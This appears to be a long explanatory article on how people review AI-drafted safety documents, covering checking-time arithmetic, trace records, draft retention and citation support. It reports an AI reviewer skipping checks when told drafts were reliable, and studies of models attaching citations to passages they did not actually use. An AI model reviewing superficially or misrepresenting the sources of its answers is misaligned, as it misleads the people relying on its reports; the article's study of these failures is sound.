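Suppose a share q of drafts contain one error that matters and the rest contain none. If a draft has an error, the reviewer takes k minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long they have already looked. The probability of finding it within V minutes is therefore 1 − e^(−V/k). Repairing an error the reviewer finds takes R minutes. An error the reviewer misses takes up c minutes later, often of someone else's time.

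After V minutes, the chance that the draft still has an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/k). The reviewer finds such an error at a rate of 1/k per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worth it as long as

q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) / k > 1

At the start V is zero, so checking pays only if the error rate q is above k/(c − R). Above that threshold, the best checking time is

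V = k × ln(q / threshold)

Lijo's example has k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which means an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft. If an escaped error takes 100 hours to fix instead (c = 6,000), the threshold falls to 0.08% and the best checking time rises to about 24 minutes.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time, c = 600 | Escaped errors | Checking time, c = 6,000 | Escaped errors |
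|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 23.9 min | 0.08% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 15.9 min | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 8.9 min | 0.08% |

When the language model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes a draft, but the escaped-error columns show that just as many errors get out. This is because the reviewer stops when the remaining chance of an error has dropped to the threshold, which depends on k, R and c but not on q. A better language model therefore saves review time without reducing escaped errors until its error rate falls below the threshold. Below that point, the reviewer stops checking drafts, and escaped errors fall along with the model's error rate.

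Making errors easier to find helps. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, with c at 600 and an error rate of 10%, the checking time drops to about 8 minutes and the share of escaped errors halves to 0.42%. On these assumptions, a company that wants safer documents may gain more from a better checking method than from a better drafting model.

A company needs evidence that its error rate is below the threshold before it stops checking drafts. If an audit of n drafts finds no errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.85% takes 352 error-free drafts of the same kind. If c is 6,000, the company needs about 3,600. Raising c tenfold thus adds about 12 minutes to each check, but requires about ten times as many error-free drafts before the company can stop checking.

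The audits also have to detect errors reliably. If the auditor catches only half the errors and finds none in 352 drafts, the lowest error rate the company can claim is 1.7%. The company should also restart the count when it adopts a new version of the language model, since the old drafts are evidence about the old version.

### The cost of over-trust

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer knows the true error rate. Over-trust means believing that drafts contain fewer errors than they do, and it leads to overreliance. Suppose c = 600 and the true error rate is 10%, but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The best checking time for a 1% error rate is less than a minute, so the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes on each draft. But escaped errors rise from 0.85% of drafts to 8.5%, which loses about 45 minutes per draft on average, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

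A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as the mistaken estimate is still high enough to justify some checking. A reviewer who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, a reviewer loses less time by guessing too high than by guessing too low.

A manager who measures only review time will see the 11.5 minutes as an improvement, but the loss appears later, perhaps in another department's budget.

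Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page financial briefs, each with nine figures for three companies, against the companies' official filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

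When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the formula predicts. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upward it checked every line in every review. Overall, it looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in another part of the experiment.

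In the over-trust test, 30% of the drafts had an error. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let no errors through. When it believed the rate was 3%, it made seven fewer lookups per draft on average, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Under the test's stated assumptions, skipping those lookups saved about 21 minutes a draft but caused losses of 135 minutes a draft.

Telling another group of reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Reviewers in this test corrected every error exposed by a line they looked up, so all the errors they missed came from lines they had not looked up.

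These results come from one AI reviewer with its costs stated in advance, and they are not evidence about people. They support the prediction about over-trust but can't confirm that better drafts leave just as many errors, because nine lookups covered the whole brief and caught every error. At the stated costs, the company could have skipped reviewing the ordinary drafts, which were written by Claude Haiku 5.5. They had no errors in 140 briefs, which puts the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, and a full check only becomes worthwhile at 4.5%.

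### Limits of the arithmetic

The formula wrongly assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. Nobody at Purolea knew that process validation was required, so another hour with the same documents would not have helped.

To allow for this in the formula, suppose that a reviewer can recognise only 80% of the errors, however long the check lasts. The 80% is invented, but any figure below 100% has the same kind of effect. With 10% of drafts in error and c at 600, the best checking time falls slightly, to 11 minutes, and 2.85% of drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%. Two percentage points of that 2.85% come from errors that the reviewer would never have recognised. Raising c to 6,000 lengthens the best checking time but does not reduce those two points. A second reviewer with different knowledge could reduce them, and so could a better language model, so the "faster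 but not cleaner" result no longer holds exactly.

Rare errors are another difficulty. In visual searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect that Lijo mentions but did not test. If document reviewers do the same, k rises as drafts improve, and a better language model could leave more errors in the final text.

A long document also breaks the assumption of one error per draft. A 208-page licence chapter can contain dozens, and 12 minutes would be far too little time to review it. The calculation works better when applied to each section or table separately, with its own k and c. A reviewer may find a wrong number in a table within a minute but need an hour to notice a missing accident scenario.

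Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks more than a well-informed reviewer and never lets fewer errors through. The logarithmic formula for checking time is less general because it assumes a constant chance of finding an error.

The hardest number to supply is c. Lijo does not measure it and leaves the estimate to the people who know the stakes. For a misfiled form, an estimate in minutes is reasonable. For a relief valve that fails to open, someone would have to convert deaths into minutes of staff time, and the reviewer who saves the time is not the person who would be hurt. If the company treats the loss as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero and checking never ends under the formula, so it can't help a reviewer who has to meet a deadline.

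The calculation is still useful for high-stakes documents. At c = 60,000, or a thousand hours, a company would need about 36,000 clean drafts before it could stop checking. No plant will write that many accident analyses, so a good record can't justify skipping the review of one. In many cases the law requires review anyway. A US drug maker, for example, must have a second person check every master production record, whatever its error rate.

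### A three-tier scheme

A company can set a rule for how much review a document needs by asking how much harm an error could do, what evidence other than the draft would expose the error, and how soon that evidence would expose it.

| Tier | Typical case | Review | Effect of a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors surface quickly and take hours to fix | One qualified person checks the draft against its sources | Spot checks, once enough audited drafts are clean |
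| 2 | Errors could mislead a decision, but a complete source file exists | A qualified person compares every statement with the file, then looks in the file for anything left out | Less time per draft, but still every draft |
| 3 | Errors could contribute to death or serious injury, and little else would catch them | A second qualified person works out the key results separately | None |

If a regulation requires more review than a document's tier does, the company follows the regulation. A document that fits two tiers goes in the higher one, unless the company splits it and reviews the parts separately.

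The index of supporting documents in a licence application belongs in tier 1. A wrong revision number is a nuisance, but the next person to open the file will probably notice it, and the correction takes minutes. Once about 350 indexes have passed audit without errors, the company could move to spot checks, but it should go back to checking every index if the vendor changes the language model.

A drug-safety narrative goes in tier 2. A wrong date could hide a side effect by making the illness appear to have begun before the patient took the drug. But the reviewer has the case file and can check each date, dose and test result against it, then read the file for anything the narrative omits. A physician still has to check the medical judgement.

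The accident analysis for the small reactor with one relief valve is in tier 3. Before opening the draft, a second engineer lists the ways pressure could build up and calculates the pressure at which the valve must open. Comparing this work with the draft exposes omissions, such as a blocked vent line that only the engineer listed. If the engineer calculates 150 kPa and the draft gives 510 kPa, the two engineers check the design record before anyone signs.

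## Recording where each statement came from

If a draft gives a relief valve's opening pressure as 510 kPa and an engineer calculates 150 kPa, someone has to find out where the draft's figure came from. They can check the trace record, which links a statement to its source, the model run that wrote it, later edits and the reviewer's decision. Without this record, engineers can search the whole document library and still not know whether the model invented the figure or copied it from an old calculation.

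### A leak limit that nearly doubled

One of the trials at Idaho National Laboratory produced a real error of this kind. Sinha Roy and colleagues had a Microsoft drafting tool, running on gpt-4o, describe the main structures of a test site for very small reactors. The design document limits leakage from the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The draft put the limit at 10,500. No source document supported that figure, and two newer chatbots given the same prompt reported 5,500.

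The error is dangerous because a building that leaked 8,000 cc/s would pass the test in the draft but fail the one in the design document. The sentence looks right because its unit and test pressure are correct.

The table shows a trace record that would expose the error. The leak figures, the quoted draft and the software come from the trial, and the retrieval settings are the baseline from the team's tests. The other details are invented.

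| Field | Entry for the leak limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source and revision | Containment design description, revision 2 | Shows whether the model had the current document |
| Exact passage | "Leak rate limit 5,500 cc/s at 10 psig" | Lets a reviewer compare the two texts without searching |
| Retrieval settings | Passages of 1,200 tokens, at most 4 per document, minimum relevance 80% | Helps explain why a passage did or didn't reach the model |
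| Prompt | Full instructions, with every retrieved passage | Shows what the model had to work from |
| Model and software version | gpt-4o; drafting tool as copied on 23 January 2026 | Identifies other drafts that may have the same fault |
| Time | 3 February 2026, 10:14 | Puts the events in order |
| Raw draft | "total leakage rates below 10,500 cc/sec at 10 psig" | Preserves what the model wrote before anyone changed it |
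| Edits | A. Reyes changed 10,500 to 5,500 on 5 February | Separates the model's words from people's |
| Reviewer | A. Reyes, nuclear safety analyst | Lets an auditor check the person's qualifications |
| Decision and reason | Corrected: "Draft contradicts design description" | Lets a later reader judge the decision |

A reviewer who puts the exact passage beside the raw draft will see the error in seconds, but needs the other fields to find its cause. If the stored prompt contains 5,500, the model was given the right number and reproduced it incorrectly. It may have combined the 10 in "10 psig" with the 5,500, although Sinha Roy and colleagues don't give a cause. If the prompt doesn't contain the passage, the search failed to retrieve it. If the prompt contains 10,500, the software probably misread the design document when it extracted the text.

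The follow-up depends on the cause of the error. After a copying error, the team should recheck the other numbers in the draft. If a search failed, the whole section may be wrong, and if a file was misread, every section that used it may be wrong.

### Why the raw draft has to be kept

A company that saves storage by keeping only the prompt and settings may not be able to reproduce the original text by rerunning the model, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. In one test, Sinha Roy and colleagues generated the same section three times with identical settings, and the drafts varied widely.

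The model may also be unavailable by the time someone investigates. The trial report is dated 27 February 2026, and the government cloud that the laboratory used was due to retire gpt-4o on 31 March. The drafting tool was a pre-release version with no version number, so the team could identify it only by the date they copied its code. An investigator starting in April would probably not have had the same model or an easy way to get the same tool.

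Some models let users fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, which makes reruns more consistent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that fixes the seed and, for every run, saves it with the software version, the model and the other settings. The tool also logs the time, length and any error of each call to the model. Even so, one of the researchers' early results disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter settings.

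By default, their tool stores only a hash of each prompt and response, not the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and changing a single character produces a different one. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy of the draft is the one the model wrote. But nobody can turn a hash back into the text, so if the draft is lost, the investigator can't use the hash to find out that the model wrote 10,500. Tetteh and colleagues chose this default to limit the sensitive data in the log, and users can switch to storing the full text. For a safety document, a company should store the full text and restrict who can read it.

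### What a link proves

Companies can record where each statement came from using PROV, a general model of provenance published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model's three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a document, dataset or chart. An activity, such as writing or translating, uses existing entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

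In one example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The chart's provenance record shows that Derek, working on behalf of a chart company, grouped the data by region and drew the graphic. It also identifies the government dataset he used. Betty can then look for the mistake at each step.

In the leak-limit record, the design description, the prompt, the raw draft and the corrected sentence are entities. Drafting and reviewing are activities, and the drafting software and the analyst are agents. Each revision is a new entity in PROV, so the record keeps both the wrong sentence and the corrected one, with a link between them.

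PROV has no ready-made terms for much of what happens in a review. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models don't specify how to represent prompts, accepted or rejected suggestions, or human validation. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends PROV to cover prompts, responses and decisions. A company that uses plain PROV has to define these terms itself, and should do so early so that departments don't define them differently.

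A bigger limitation is that a false sentence can have a complete provenance record. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a statement that is derived from a source and one that the source supports. If the model read "5,500" in the design document and wrote "10,500", the draft is derived from that document but contradicts it. A PROV record could describe that history perfectly, but someone would still have to read both texts to find out whether the document supports the draft.

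Wang and colleagues also classify links by how they are made. The most reliable links are automatic logs, kept by the drafting software, of which passages went into a prompt. A person or another model can also judge afterwards whether a passage supports a sentence. The weakest links are citations written by the drafting model itself, because it may cite a passage that it didn't use or that doesn't support the sentence. A trace record should therefore state who or what made each link.

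In the Idaho comparison, the Microsoft tool mentioned document numbers in the text but gave no reference list. ChatGPT gave a reference list but didn't connect individual claims to it, while Claude cited a document and section for each technical detail. Claude's citations are the easiest to check, but the model generated them, and they are unverified until someone checks the cited sections.

### Making changes to the record visible

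Suppose a company discovers after an accident that nobody reviewed the leak limit. If the trace record is an ordinary database, an administrator could add an approval and backdate it eight months.

In a tamper-evident log, every new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator with full control could recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as an independent timestamping service. The recalculated hashes would then not match the outsider's copy. Storing a separate hash of each response, as Tetteh and colleagues do, doesn't give this protection by itself, because someone who can edit the log can replace the hash along with the text.

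Tamper-evident records seem to be rare in tracing systems. Wang and colleagues found no mention of them, or of signed records, in the descriptions of the systems they compared. They point out that a record without these protections is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it. Their survey isn't exhaustive, and a vendor may have protections that its paper doesn't mention.

The method also can't detect an entry that was false from the start, such as an approval by someone who never read the page.

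### When a source changes

Trace records also have to let reviewers work forwards, from a source to everything that relies on it. Suppose revision 3 of the design description lowers the leak limit to 4,000 cc/s. The statements below are invented examples from a single safety analysis.

| Statement | What it links to | Re-review? |
|---|---|---|
| "Leakage must stay below 5,500 cc/s at 10 psig." | The changed passage | Yes, the figure is out of date |
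| "The building passes the leak test at 5,500 cc/s or less." | The first statement | Yes |
| "An accident would expose the public to less than the permitted dose." | A calculation that assumes leakage of 5,500 cc/s | Yes, after an engineer checks the calculation |
| "The building once housed another experimental reactor." | An unchanged passage in the same document | No, but the record should cite the new revision |
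| "Past tests found very little leakage." | Nothing | Yes, because nobody can show that the change leaves it unaffected |

The dose calculation may well still hold, since a tighter building leaks less, but an engineer has to decide whether it does, and the record should include the reason. If the result doesn't change, the statements that depend on it don't need another review.

Following links won't find missing statements. If revision 3 adds a requirement to test the door seals separately, no existing statement links to it, so the safety analysis is now incomplete. Someone also has to read the list of changes and consider what the document should now contain.

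Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a system that would organise this work for medical devices around a "source-linked safety item". Each item holds one candidate statement, its evidence and the reviewer's decision, much like a trace record. It also lists the assumptions an expert needs to check and flags problems such as weak support or a possible duplicate.

In their example, a software change alters how an infusion pump detects a blocked tube and when it sounds the alarm. The system retrieves the linked requirements, hazards, tests, complaints and earlier decisions, and the model proposes that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough medicine. The reviewer merges this with an existing hazard and records that the hazard file already covers blockages, but that the new timing adds another cause and affects a test. Someone who later saw only the word "merged" could conclude that the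 software change had made no difference.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues haven't yet tested the system, so there is no evidence that the extra fields reduce errors or save reviewers time. They plan to compare the system with simple prompting and with ordinary retrieval, using unpublished or newly built cases so that the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.

The Idaho laboratory is trying to link documents directly to engineering data. Its "digital thread" is a connected set of project data meant to store each design fact in one authoritative place. A central hub, DeepLynx Nexus, exchanges data with the engineering programs. Sinha Roy and colleagues connected the drafting tool to the hub so that it could look up design requirements, and changed its instructions so that it would search there before reporting that information was unavailable. In principle, an engineer who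 changes the leak limit could then find every place that uses it.

The tool queries the hub with the user's login. This lets the hub treat the query as the user's own, but the trace record should also state that software made the query. Otherwise it could look as if an engineer had personally checked the value.

However, the data behind a live link can change after someone signs the document. An inspector who follows the link in 2030 might find 4,000 cc/s beside an analysis that the reviewer approved when the value was 5,500 cc/s. The trace record therefore needs both the link and a copy of the value as the reviewer saw it, with its version and the time.

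Staff still maintained the digital thread by hand at the time of the trial. None of the team's three evaluations compared drafts written with and without the connection, so they don't show whether the connection would have prevented the 10,500 error.

### Wrong links, lost links and deleted drafts

A link to the wrong item is hard to notice because it opens a real document. The document may be last year's revision, or it may describe a similar valve or another reactor. Software that only tests whether links open will miss the error. Reviewers can best catch it by checking the revision and equipment number as well as the figure.

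People often lose the link between a statement and its source when they copy a section into another program, merge two paragraphs or rewrite a sentence. The link either disappears or still points to the source of the old wording. Giving every statement a permanent identifier helps with copying and merging. When someone changes the wording, the software should mark the link as unchecked.

Gaps can also begin during drafting. Tetteh and colleagues list several, including unlogged calls to the model, results recorded under different model versions, and standing instructions that change between runs.

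The loss of a draft is harder to repair, and a clear example comes from policing. A police report isn't a safety document, but in both cases a person signs an AI draft that others will rely on. Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, writes reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF reported that the software kept no drafts. An officer could paste the text into the department's own system, and the original draft disappeared when the window closed. At a roundtable, an Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

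The audit log could show that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not which words the AI had written or whether the officer had changed any. Some departments couldn't list the reports that had been drafted with AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that their reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "draft one".

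Another Axon manager compared the software to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every draft. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is the only author, whereas a Draft One report combines the software's text with the officer's edits. EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, but its argument here is stronger. Comparing the AI draft with the final report shows what the officer added or corrected, although an unchanged draft doesn't prove that nobody checked it.

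California enacted SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under the resulting law, *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency that uses AI to write a report must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

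California's law requires agencies to keep only the first draft, which it defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An earlier version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, would have required them to keep every draft. A defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report and see what changed overall, but not when or why. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification of accuracy, according to EFF, and California's law adds the requirement to keep the first draft.

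Axon added draft retention for US state and local police in December 2025 and linked the feature to the new legislation (Axon, 2025). According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the option is off until an agency turns it on, and it saves only the unedited first draft. Officers can also type or dictate extra details for the model to use. The audit trail records that they did so, but the system doesn't keep what they entered, so nobody can trace a sentence based on those details to its source.

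An agency can also set the software to delete a draft when the retention period for its source footage ends. Axon advises against this setting if reports have to outlast the footage. A manufacturer or plant operator could make the same mistake by letting its drafting software delete prompts and drafts on its own schedule. It should keep both for as long as it keeps the signed document.

### The audit walk

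An auditor can test a trace record by following a sample of statements in both directions.

1. Decide in advance what counts as a broken link. It should include a missing source, the wrong revision, a passage that doesn't support the statement, a missing raw draft and a missing review decision.
2. Number every statement in the signed document, including those with no link, and choose 60 at random.
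3. Walk each statement back. Open the source at the recorded revision, read the passage, and check it against the prompt and the raw draft.
4. Walk each statement forward through the edits to the signed wording. Check who reviewed it, whether that person was qualified, what they decided and why, and whether the sign-off came after the last edit.
5. Count a link as broken if the records don't settle the question. An explanation from the project manager is not a record.

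If none of the 60 sampled statements has a broken link, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the same formula used for error-free drafts, that no more than about 5% of all the statements have one. If 5% of the links were broken, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be less than one in twenty.

Finding no broken links in a sample of 60 statements still allows for nearly 100 in a document with 2,000 statements. Lowering the upper bound on the rate of broken links to 1% takes 299 statements without a broken link. If the auditor finds one among the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%, and it would be wrong to report the sample as clean after repairing that link.

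For the calculation to hold, the auditor must also sample from the whole document. Broken links often occur together, for example when someone pastes in an entire section, so 60 good links from one section prove little about the rest. As well as the sample, the auditor should check the leak limit and every other figure that could contribute to an accident, because a sample could miss them.

Tracing statements back to their sources won't reveal omissions, so the auditor should also choose entries from the hazard log and check that the document deals with each one.

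## Showing reviewers sources, explanations and confidence

An auditor can spend a day tracing a sample of 60 statements to their sources, but the reviewer who signs the document has to judge all 2,000 statements, usually from what the drafting software shows beside the text. The table describes six kinds of display, using the sentence "The relief valve opens at 150 kPa" as an example.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | Judgement it should help with |
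|---|---|---|
| Passage-level citation | A link to one paragraph of the valve calculation | Does any source say this? |
| Side-by-side source view | That paragraph next to the sentence, with "150 kPa" highlighted in both | Do the two texts agree in every detail? |
| Mark on an unsupported statement | A red underline, because software found no matching passage | Which statements need a search? |
| Comparison with the previous version | "Last issue: 105 kPa" | Did someone intend this change? |
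| Confidence score | "92%" | How much checking does this need? |
| The model's stated reasons | "The calculation is newer than the data sheet, so I used its value." | Is the choice sound? |

Citations, source views and version comparisons give the reviewer a second text to check the draft against. Confidence scores and stated reasons usually come from the same model that wrote the draft, and a red underline shows only that another program flagged the text.

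Even with a good source view, reviewers must check some things themselves. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's purpose. A passage can support a sentence but describe a different reactor, so the display should show the document's title, revision and plant next to the passage.

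The length of the passage matters too. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged passages that a new method had identified as the basis for a model's answers, and 82% of the time they thought the amount of information was right. Long passages were hard to use even when they had no unnecessary information, and one participant wanted highlighting to show which sentence went with which part of the answer.

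A version comparison helps reviewers spot changes nobody asked for, such as a redraft that turns "must" into "should" in a paragraph the engineer meant to leave alone. But it draws attention away from unchanged text, so a wrong pressure carried over from last year's version will look approved.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations together fully support. *MedCite* (2025), which tests medical answers with citations, measures recall by combining all the documents cited for a statement and judging whether they support it.

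Suppose a draft section on the relief valve has 40 statements and 50 citations, and an engineer reads every cited passage. If 42 citations support their statements, precision is 42/50, or 84%. If 34 statements have full support, recall is 34/40, or 85%. The eight bad citations waste reviewers' time or falsely reassure them. The six statements without full support each need a better source, correction or deletion.

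An uncited statement lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a model can reach high precision by citing sources only for the easy statements. A company that gets only one of these figures from a vendor should ask for the other.

Neither figure measures completeness. If the draft never mentions a blocked vent line, there is no statement or citation to count, and the section still gets 84% and 85%. Removing important content can even improve the score. If one of the six unsupported statements is the draft's only mention of the vent line and has no citation, deleting it raises recall to 34/39, or 87%.

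How partial support is counted also changes the result. *MedCite*'s judge can give half a mark when a source supports part of a statement. If four of the six statements had partial support and the company counted half marks towards recall, the figure would rise from 85% to 90% for the same text. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that experts rate each source as giving direct support, partial support, no support or a contradiction. These ratings are more useful to a reviewer than an average because a contradicted statement is more urgent than one that lacks a reference.

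### How often citations support the text

The most detailed recent measurements come from medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 language models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, and another language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Two of the researchers each labelled 70 cases without seeing the judging model's verdicts, and they agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other.

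Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini did best, with 78.3% fully supported, and GPT-4.1-mini did worst, with 13.2%. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claims; usually, the claim added a detail that the quotation didn't support. One answer advised pregnant women at risk of pre-eclampsia to take low-dose aspirin from week 12. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.

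An unsupported detail is easy to miss in a safety document when the source supports everything around it. For example, a draft might say that the relief valve opens at 150 kPa "within 2 seconds" but quote a passage that gives only the pressure. A smaller group of claims overstated the source's recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must".

Most of these details had support in the source, but the drafting model had often chosen too short a quotation. When a model looked for the missing support in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the fully supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A missing quotation and an invented starting week look the same to a reviewer on the screen, but the first takes a minute to fix and the second could harm someone. Telling the models that quotations must cover every point of a claim helped most of them, but their quotations still left some points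 unsupported.

These conditions are favourable because Zhang and colleagues wrote only questions whose answers were in the guidelines, whereas a plant's document library often lacks the answer.

Kevin Wu and others found similar problems in 2025 with SourceCheckup, which tests whether cited sources support medical answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rates for whole responses and individual statements are easy to confuse. If each statement has a 95% chance of full support, and the faults are independent, a ten-statement answer has only a 60% chance of being fully supported, and a long document has almost no chance.

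A company could have software check the citations and mark the doubtful ones, but the checkers make many mistakes. *Med-V1* (2026) compared them with experts' assessments of medical citations and found that GPT-5 was right 70% of the time and the best small specialised model 75%. If a checker were right 75% of the time on both good and faulty statements in the relief-valve section, it would mark about 13 of the 40 statements. Only four or five of those would be faulty, and it would miss one or two of the six faulty statements.

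### Citing a passage the model did not use

A citation can support a statement even if the model got the statement from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The model seemed to have written the answer first and then attached a passage that looked right.

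Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control. In one case the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman TV episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the TV episode.

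On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations moved to the doctored passage, compared with 2.9% on ordinary web text. The control mattered because one version of the test gave meaningless rates of 79% to 90%. In that version, the answer already cited the passage elsewhere, so the passage would have counted as cited even without the planted words.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it had not used the passages. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these answers still had a citation.

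A reviewer can accept a sentence if the cited passage supports it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. That process matters more to an auditor, who can't use the citation as proof of which document the model relied on.

A citation can mislead a reviewer when the model's memory and the source disagree. For example, a model may give a typical opening pressure for relief valves from memory and cite the plant's own calculation for it. Abbas and colleagues tested whether a standard support checker could detect such answers, and it did no better than chance. For one model, 35 answers came from memory, and none of the passages cited for them contained the value given. The checker still gave these answers a higher average support score than answers that came from the passages.

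A plain text search for the number would have found all 35. It would also have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the cited answers that did come from the passages. The check takes little effort to run before human review and suits safety documents because they contain many numbers, but it needs to handle unit changes and rounding.

The largest model in that family was more helpful in about a quarter of its records, where it gave both the value in the passage and the value from its training, and flagged that the source looked wrong. Drafting software could show these flags to the reviewer instead of removing them. Some will be false alarms, since a plant can have an unusual valve for a good reason.

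### Do sources and explanations help people find errors?

The view that explanations help when they make checking easier goes back to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Whether they accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could gain. An explanation reduced overreliance when checking it was much easier than solving the maze.

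Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, used the same idea to make sense of a mixed set of earlier experiments. They argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. In Lijo's formula for checking time, a useful display lowers k, the average time to find an error.

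By this argument, a side-by-side view should work well for catching a miscopied pressure, because a reviewer can compare 510 with 150 in a second. It should help much less with a claim like "No credible accident raises the pressure above 200 kPa", because no single passage can confirm it and the engineer has to redo the analysis.

In an experiment with language models, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers but didn't eliminate overreliance. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such inconsistencies. Companies should be wary of software that removes contradictions before the reviewer can see them.

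*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies which found that people often don't open links to outside pages and engage more with evidence shown in the same window. This favours the side-by-side view over a bare citation.

Most people in these experiments were not experts, but *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed display on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, based on four papers about exploring Mars. They had ordinary source links for one text. For the other, the software split the AI's answers into claims, matched the claims with evidence, and showed which ones lacked support and what the answers had left out.

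With the detailed display, participants' average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they kept about as much of the AI's text as before (75% against 73%, measured by how many words they changed), and they found the display harder to use. Some blamed clutter and lack of time.

This result shows that making reviewers more suspicious may not change what they do. The display may still have helped them find errors, since Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted edits rather than corrected errors, and a reviewer can fix the most dangerous mistake in a safety analysis by changing one number. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, found that those who trusted AI more reported checking its drafts less completely, but the NASA experiment suggests that lowering trust is not enough to improve review.

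### Marks for omissions and unsupported statements

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that marks the two kinds of error that matter most in a summary. It puts red marks on summary sentences that seem to lack support and blue marks on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 75 AI-written medical summaries, about half of them with the marks. The clinicians highlighted important omissions and edited the text.

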